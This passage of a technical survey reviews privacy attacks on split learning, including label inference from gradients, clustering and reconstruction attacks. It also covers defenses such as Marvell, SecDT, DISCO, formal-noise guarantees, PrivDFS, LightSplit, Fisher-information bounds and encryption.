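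In the BiSR attack described by Liu and colleagues, the server needs only the public model from which fine-tuning began, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little. The server first uses the public weights to train a network that turns smashed data back into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. It then uses these embeddings to guide a search for text whose gradients match those from the client. Using both smashed data and gradients recovers more accurate and coherent text than using either alone. The attack should be weaker if the client starts from a private model or if training changes the weights a lot.

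### Reading labels from gradients

Sometimes the labels are the main secret. In *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) give the example of a media platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform knows what each person watches, and the company knows who bought the product. To predict purchases together, the platform runs the first layers of the model as the client and the company runs the rest as the server. The company doesn't share its labels, but it has to return a gradient for every person, and the platform knows which gradient belongs to whom.

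If the model gives a person a probability p of buying, the gradient of the usual logistic loss at the model's output is p − y, where y is 1 if the person bought and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.1, the gradient is −0.9 for a buyer and 0.1 for a non-buyer, so the buyer's gradient is nine times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign.

The server's layers multiply this number by a list of numbers, v, to produce the gradient at the cut layer. If v is (2, 1) for both people, the client receives (−1.8, −0.9) for the buyer and (0.2, 0.1) for the non-buyer. The buyer's gradient is still nine times as long as the non-buyer's and points in the opposite direction. In a real network v varies from person to person, but Li and colleagues found that its length was similar for both classes and that any two of these lists formed an acute angle.

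They attribute the acute angles to common operations such as ReLU, whose output never falls as its input rises. These operations do not guarantee acute angles, because the weights between them can be negative. For instance, a network with ReLU can compute the absolute value of a number, which has a gradient of 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The support for this step comes from the measurements.

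Li and colleagues base one attack on each difference. The first scores each record by the length of its gradient, assuming that longer gradients belong to the positive class. This works when a model's predictions are less confident for positives than for negatives, as is common for purchases and diseases. It fails on a non-buyer whom the model rates at p = 0.9, because that gradient is as long as the missed buyer's. The second attack uses the gradient's direction, which is still correct for that non-buyer. A record whose gradient points the same way as most others belongs to the larger class, so the client only has to know which outcome is rarer.

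They measure the damage by leak AUC, the area under the curve that plots the attacker's true positives against its false positives at every possible threshold. If r is the attacker's scoring rule and t the threshold,

leak AUC(r) = ∫ TPR_r(t) dFPR_r(t)

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive record scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the score separates the classes perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In early training on Criteo, a large set of advertising records, the length attack stayed above 0.9 and the direction attack reached 1. Both were close to 1 throughout training on skin images labeled for cancer. For these measurements, Li and colleagues gave the direction attack the gradient of one known positive record. This is a generous assumption, but it only spares the attack the step of working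 out which direction is positive.

### Marvell

In Marvell, the defense proposed in the same paper, the server adds random noise to each gradient before sending it to the client. The noise averages zero, so the gradients remain correct on average. The server draws the noise from separate distributions for positive and negative records, chosen to make the two sets of gradients as alike as possible within a limit on total noise. Much of the noise lies along the line between the two classes' average gradients, where it best hides the difference between the classes.

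Li and colleagues prove a limit on the leak. They measure the difference between the two noisy distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, added in both directions. If the total is at most ε, with ε below 4, no scoring rule can have a leak AUC above

1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8

The limit is 0.595 at ε = 0.04. In practice, Marvell calculates the noise as if the gradients followed a normal distribution, so the limit is only as reliable as that approximation.

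With strong noise, both attacks on the skin images fell to about 0.5. The noise slows training and may reduce accuracy, with a greater loss as the noise gets stronger. Li and colleagues compared Marvell with noise of equal strength in every direction, using more than 20 training runs per method on each dataset. For the same quality of model, Marvell almost always leaked less. On the skin images, the direction attack stayed above 0.9 even with heavy equal-strength noise, while Marvell reduced it to about 0.6.

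They leave open whether a client could combine the gradients it receives over time for one record. This could matter a great deal, because each skin image was used 1,000 times in training and averaging tends to cancel noise.

### More than two classes

Both of those attacks apply only to yes-or-no labels. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) extended the idea to any number of classes. The output gradient then has one entry per class, which is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. With three classes and equal predictions, every record of the first class gives (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) and every record of the second gives (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Gradients from the same class point the same way, and those from different classes are 120 degrees apart.

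The attacker scales all gradients to the same length and sorts them into as many clusters as there are classes, using one labeled record per class to start and name the clusters. Liu and Lyu tested the attack on six datasets, including CIFAR-100 and microscope images of possible tumors, and it recovered every label in all six when applied at the last layer. At the first layer, far from the labels, accuracy was still 96.4% on the tumor images but fell to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives about 1%. The attack was also weaker with batches of a single record and in some late stages of training, when gradients had become small. Differential privacy blocked the attack only when it added enough noise to ruin the model.

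### Labels in U-shaped training

A server in U-shaped split learning can also use the clustering attack, since the client sends it gradients. *UnSplit* describes a different attack on this arrangement for when the client keeps only the last layer. The server makes a random copy of that layer, calculates the gradient each possible label would produce, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one the client sent. Erdoğan and colleagues report perfect accuracy when the client trains on one record at a time.

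Their formula compares the gradients of the last layer's weights. Only the part for the true label has a reversed sign, so even a random copy gives the right answer. But in the protocol that Gupta and Raskar described, the client keeps those gradients and sends only the gradient for the server's outputs. The client's unknown weights have already mixed that gradient, so the perfect score may not carry over to a client that sends only what the protocol requires.

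Other attacks don't depend on this detail. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained a substitute for the label holder's layers and recovered 97% to 99.9% of labels when the label holder had only the last two or three layers. Liu and Lyu object that this attacker must collect every gradient and know how common each label is.

SDAR infers labels as well as pictures. In U-shaped training, the server adds a second simulated part for the client's final layers and replaces some auxiliary labels with random ones to keep this part from memorizing them. Without the random labels, SDAR's accuracy could drop almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues recovered about 98% of CIFAR-10's labels at every cut they tested, while PCAT did no better than guessing at the deepest cut. The server had trained its layers on the same private records, so their classes were easier to tell apart than those of new pictures.

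### Training on fake labels

In *Training on Fake Labels*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed SecDT, a later defense that changes the labels themselves. The label holder divides each real label into several fake ones. For example, "bought" might become any of four labels and "did not buy" any of four others, so the model learns eight classes. Two buyers' gradients then often point in different directions. To get a real prediction, the label holder adds up the scores within each group of fake labels. SecDT also scales the gradients in a batch to the same length, which removes the clue that the length attack uses. It adds noise to the labels to hide how many fake classes there are.

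On Criteo, the length attack's AUC was 0.52 and the direction attack's was 0.56, while the model's AUC on its own task was about 0.77–0.78. Model completion, the strongest attack tested, still reached 0.63. In that attack, the client adds new final layers to its part of the network and trains them with a few labeled records. On CIFAR-10, the same attack identified 13.3% of labels, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the model's accuracy was 84.8%. SecDT added about 11% to the training time.

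This defense harms the model less than heavy noise would, but it has no mathematical limit like Marvell's. The model completion attack also kept working until each real label had about ten fake ones. Jiang and colleagues did not test Liu and Lyu's clustering attack, and a client with several labeled records per class might be able to match the extra clusters to the real labels.

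## Defenses from Raskar's group and from others, 2021 to 2026

The main later defenses from Raskar's group protect split inference, in which the client runs its layers of an already trained network on a new record and the server runs the rest to make a prediction. The server sends back no gradient, so the client's weights stay fixed and the server cannot hijack them. These defenses do not prevent hijacking during training. A clinic with too few scans to train a network alone still needs joint training, which a malicious server can attack.

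Raskar co-wrote *DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) and *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2023). Neither main text contains a reply to Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi. The 2023 paper covers only inference and assumes that developers can train the models privately.

### DISCO and NoPeek-Infer

DISCO deletes some of the smashed data's channels, which often look like rough versions of the picture. Singh and colleagues noticed that the channels largely repeat one another, so an attacker can still work from those that remain. The client therefore first cuts a 112 × 112 photograph into 64 tiles, enlarges each tile to full size and gives each one its own channel. Deleting a channel is then more likely to remove information that the others lack.

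A small extra network on the client scores the channels separately for each picture, and the client sets a chosen share of them to zero. The developers train this network against a simulated attacker, which learns to reconstruct the picture or infer a private attribute from the remaining channels. The scoring network learns to make the attacker fail while keeping the server's predictions accurate.

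In tests on face photographs, images reconstructed from an unprotected network had a structural similarity of 0.88 to the originals, and the network's predictions were 97.35% accurate. DISCO reduced the similarity to 0.38 and the accuracy to 95.66%. An older method, which trains the client's layers against a simulated attacker, reduced them to 0.68 and 97.15%.

The 0.38 comes from an attacker that knows the client's weights and searches for a picture that would produce the same smashed data. Singh and colleagues call this the stronger attack, but a decoder trained on matched pairs of pictures and smashed data did significantly better against DISCO. The decoder adapts to the defense because it learns from smashed data that DISCO has already pruned. They report that the decoder's pictures were realistic but lost the person's identity. DISCO therefore still gives faces useful protection, but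 0.38 overstates how well it resists the best attack they tried.

Hiding an attribute is harder when the task depends on it. When the server's task was to detect smiles, DISCO reduced an attacker's accuracy at inferring gender from 72.9% to 61.2%. It reduced accuracy at inferring whether the person's mouth was open by less, from 81.4% to 78.3%, because detecting smiles requires much of the same information.

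Singh and colleagues also claim that DISCO is guaranteed to reduce the information that the smashed data carries about the picture. Their derivation does not establish this, so the case for DISCO rests on its experiments. The derivation covers random deletion, not the learned deletion that DISCO uses, and it wrongly treats the entropy of a product as the sum of the entropies of its factors. For example, suppose a channel holds 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a coin toss decides whether to replace it with 0. The channel and the coin each have one bit of entropy, but their product has only 1.5 bits.

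*NoPeek-Infer* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adapted NoPeek to split inference. The owner trains the whole network on its own premises with the distance-correlation penalty and splits it only afterwards, so the server receives nothing from the leaky early rounds of training. Vepakomma and colleagues report that the method resisted reconstruction on face datasets and kept good classification accuracy. Like NoPeek, it offers no guarantee against a better decoder.

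### Noise with a formal guarantee

By 2023 the group had concluded that practice attackers could not reliably measure protection, because a future attacker may be stronger. Singh and colleagues therefore sought a guarantee against any attacker, including one that knows the encoder (the client's layers) and the whole defense.

Ordinary differential privacy does not suit this task. When each client protects its own record, the standard definition requires any two records to produce nearly indistinguishable outputs. A server that cannot distinguish a cat from a dog cannot classify them. Singh and colleagues require this only of similar inputs. If M is the client's encoder with noise added, then for any inputs x and x′ within a distance R of each other, and any set of outputs S,

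P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means the output barely helps an attacker tell whether the input was x or x′, and δ allows a small probability that this guarantee fails. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two pictures are, so a separate network first reduces each picture to eight or ten numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers.

The amount of noise depends on the encoder's local sensitivity, which is the most its output can change per unit of distance near the input:

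Δ(x, R) = max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ within R of x

Suppose R is 1, and moving an input that far changes encoder A's output by at most 2 and encoder B's by at most 20. At ε = 1, the client adds noise of scale 2 to A's output and of scale 20 to B's. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each scale length from zero, so no output is more than e times as likely for one input as for its neighbor. If the client added noise of only scale 2 to B's output, some outputs could be e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely for one input as for its neighbor.

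If encoder B only multiplied encoder A's output by ten, the useful signal would also grow tenfold, so adding ten times as much noise to B's output would not hurt accuracy more. Accuracy suffers when an encoder reacts strongly to small differences between similar pictures without moving the classes further apart. Singh and colleagues found that training against a practice attacker made the encoder less sensitive, which may explain why such training helps.

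The sensitivity varies from picture to picture, so the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the picture. The group deals with this by adapting propose-test-release, a method from 2009:

1. The client proposes a bound on the sensitivity. In the experiments this was the average over the training data plus three standard deviations.
2. It finds the largest neighborhood of the picture in which the encoder respects the bound, halves its size and adds noise to the result.
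3. If the noisy result is too small, the client sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the encoder's output with noise scaled to the proposed bound.

The test and the release each add to the privacy loss, so the theorem gives a total of 2ε. The table shows accuracy for an encoder trained with a practice attacker and two other techniques.

| Dataset | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | Guessing |
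|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.1% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 75.1% | 51.4% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 69.5% | 67.8% | 55.4% | 37.1% | 10% |
| UTKFace | 71.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% | about 50% |

Under ordinary local differential privacy at ε = 1, Singh and colleagues got 10.8% accuracy on MNIST, hardly better than guessing. Their weaker privacy definition makes prediction possible, but strict settings still reduce accuracy substantially.

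They also trained decoders on the protected outputs. On UTKFace with R = 0.1, the value used in the accuracy tests, tightening ε from 10 to 1 lowered structural similarity only from 0.519 to 0.481. Reducing each face to ten numbers had probably removed most of the detail already.

The guarantee covers one picture sent for prediction, and it hides which of several similar pictures the client holds. It does not hide what those pictures have in common, which could include a diagnosis. Sending the same picture repeatedly weakens the protection, as in differential privacy generally. The user must choose R, and there is no obvious right value for a medical scan. Unusual pictures, which may be the important ones in a hospital, may get no answer.

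The calculation took 2 seconds per picture for MNIST and 3.5 for UTKFace on an ordinary processor. It works only for encoders built with ReLU, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) cite this method when criticizing the broader approach of making inputs indistinguishable. They say the approach works well against attempts to detect whether a record was in the training data, but is less efficient and less effective against reconstruction.

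### Benchmarks and an outside test

In DISCO's tests, the best attack depended on the defense. The trained decoder worked better against DISCO, while searching for a matching picture worked better against every other defense tested. A defense tested against only one attack can therefore look safer than it is.

Zhang (2021) built a benchmark for split inference in *Computational Privacy with Split Learning*, an MIT thesis that Raskar supervised. The benchmark varies how many leaked pairs of records and smashed data the attacker has, and whether the attacker knows the model's weights or the general distribution of the data. Zhang measured both the quality of the reconstructions and the attacker's accuracy at inferring private attributes.

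The group later released an open platform for such tests. In *SIMBA*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested different ways of obscuring smashed data against reconstruction attacks that assume different background knowledge, and compared the resulting privacy and accuracy. They published the code, the trained models and a dataset of obscured smashed data so outsiders can try new attacks on the same material.

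By then, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), working outside Raskar's group, had tested defenses of this kind in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* and found that obscured smashed data still contained private features. Their attack, Sensitive Feature Distillation, restored those features despite the existing defenses they tested, and they concluded that the defenses were inadequate against reconstruction. This supports the Raskar group's own doubts about practice attackers.

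### Dividing the data among several servers

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes PrivDFS, a defense for split inference that sends each server only part of the smashed data. The client runs a single convolutional layer, then blurs, mixes and shuffles the result and divides it into shares, usually three. Each server processes its own share, and the client combines the servers' outputs.

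On CIFAR-10, an attacker with one share and a separate collection of similar pictures reconstructed images with a structural similarity of 0.432 to the originals, compared with 0.952 for ordinary split inference. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.5%. Most of the effect came from cutting the channels into patches and scattering them among the shares. Without this step, similarity rose to 0.909 and accuracy to 96.4%.

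Liu and colleagues tested attackers that adapt to the defense. Such an attacker can send pictures through the client's layers, collect the resulting shares and train a powerful image generator to reconstruct the pictures from them. When the attacker had auxiliary data from the same distribution as the private data, its reconstructions reached a similarity of 0.472 to the originals. Training the client against such a generator reduced the similarity to 0.268 with almost no further loss of accuracy.

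To defend against an attacker with unlimited data, they gave users secret keys that determine how the client shuffles its data. A generator trained with the target's key still reached 0.77, but it reached only 0.19 without that key. Accuracy fell from 91.1% with two keys to 85.0% with sixteen.

PrivDFS also depends on the servers not pooling their shares. Three colluding servers out of six gained little more information than one server out of three, but Liu and colleagues assume that fewer than half are compromised. A hospital that distrusts one provider would have to find several that it trusts not to collude.

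### Defenses during training

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) works during training, in the U-shaped arrangement. It multiplies the smashed data by a fixed random matrix, which reduces, for example, 4,096 numbers to 512 and permanently discards information. If a client sent only the sum of two numbers, (1, 4) and (2, 3) would both arrive as 5. An optional penalty also pulls the outputs for each class closer together, so individual pictures stand out less.

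The server knows the matrix and uses it to convert the data back to its original size, without the discarded part. In the tests, the server then ran existing attacks on the result. Against SDAR, reducing the data eightfold lowered structural similarity from 0.832 to 0.524, and a 32-fold reduction lowered it by 58%. Accuracy fell by between 3.2% and 6.0% on CIFAR-10, from an undefended 87.2%, and by between 5.0% and 13.7% on CIFAR-100. The accuracy and attack figures come from separate experiments with different set-ups, so they do not measure the trade-off between privacy and accuracy within a single system.

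The results for UnSplit are less convincing. Its reconstructions were entirely black, and its errors were identical at every level of compression and with every random matrix. The attack's search had probably failed, so these results are weak evidence of how much information remained. The penalty had mixed effects. A weight of 0.01 reduced SDAR's similarity to 0.374. At 0.1 the similarity was back at 0.527, although another measure of visual likeness continued to improve.

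LightSplit lost the least accuracy when all clients shared the same first layers. One colluding client can then give the server those weights, a weakness the original turn-taking protocol also has. Cihangiroglu and colleagues do not address attacks on shared weights, label leakage or hijacking, and they give no formal guarantee. Pulling each class into a tight cluster may make labels easier to infer.

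Two other defenses address gaps that LightSplit leaves. Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023) designed one to resist hijacking, in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*. The client keeps only its largest outputs, limits their size, sets some to zero at random and adds noise to the rest. The other party treats its gradients in a similar way. Noise in the smashed data can in principle limit what each message reveals, whatever the server has done to the client's layers, unlike the noisy weight updates that Gawron and Stubbings tested. But the client sends outputs for each record many times during training, so the total leak still grows. Mao and colleagues report that their defense balances privacy and accuracy better than existing methods in most cases.

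In *DiffusedSplitFed*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) tested a defense on medical images of skin lesions, embryos and births. Their system adds noise to the smashed data, then passes it through a denoising network that should keep what the task needs. They report that it resisted reconstruction better than an undefended system and still outlined the relevant structures competitively. Their attacker trained on protected smashed data with the original images, so it could adapt to the defense. But the attacker was passive and used only smashed data from the first round. The denoising network also learns partly by reproducing the unprotected smashed data, which seems to work against the defense's purpose.

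### Measuring leakage with Fisher information

Fisher information offers a way to limit the attacker's accuracy without choosing an attack. It measures how strongly a noisy output depends on the input. If J lists how much each number in the smashed data changes with each pixel, and the client adds normally distributed noise with variance σ², the Fisher information is

F = JᵀJ / σ²

Under the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of the input has an error covariance of at least F⁻¹. For a single pixel x and an output of 2x with noise of variance 1, F is 4, so the attacker's mean squared error is at least 0.25. If the output were 20x, the bound would fall to 0.0025, and the client would need noise of variance 100 to bring it back to 0.25.

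In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023), Maeng and colleagues used Fisher information to decide how much noise a client should add in split inference. They state that split inference is not private without such a step, because attackers can invert the smashed data.

Deng and colleagues use Fisher information to estimate the attacker's uncertainty and report that the estimate tracks the success of actual attacks. When they compare measures, they describe distance correlation, which NoPeek uses, as easy to compute but providing no bound on the attacker's error.

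These bounds apply to an attacker that knows the client's weights and the defense, but the client must add the noise, since without it the bound on the error is zero. The simple version also assumes an unbiased attacker, whose guesses are right on average for every possible input. A decoder that has learned what faces look like is biased toward plausible faces and can do better than the bound. Maeng and colleagues developed a correction for this, which requires an estimate of how the private data is distributed.

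### Encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. If a client encrypts 2 and 3, the server can add them to get an encrypted 5 that only the client can read. In split learning, the client would encrypt its smashed data, the server would run its layers on the encrypted numbers, and the client would decrypt the result. Without the key, the server could not use the smashed data to train a decoder that produces readable output, or to steer the client toward a feature space it can decode. Secure multi-party computation gives similar protection by splitting each number into random-looking shares, which several parties process together.

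An attacker who knows everything about such a system except the key, or the other parties' shares, learns nothing useful from the protected numbers. But gradients or outputs that the client sends in readable form can still leak information, and encryption alone does not stop a server from spoiling the model by returning wrong results.

The main obstacle is overhead. Homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication, so ReLU and similar operations need approximations or extra exchanges between the parties. Mao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the overhead was still "far away from practical uses". Liu and colleagues consider cryptographic methods impractical when people need predictions quickly. In 2026, Cihangiroglu and colleagues still put the increase in computation at orders of magnitude, too much for clients with limited hardware. Split learning's low computing requirements were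 meant to help those clients.
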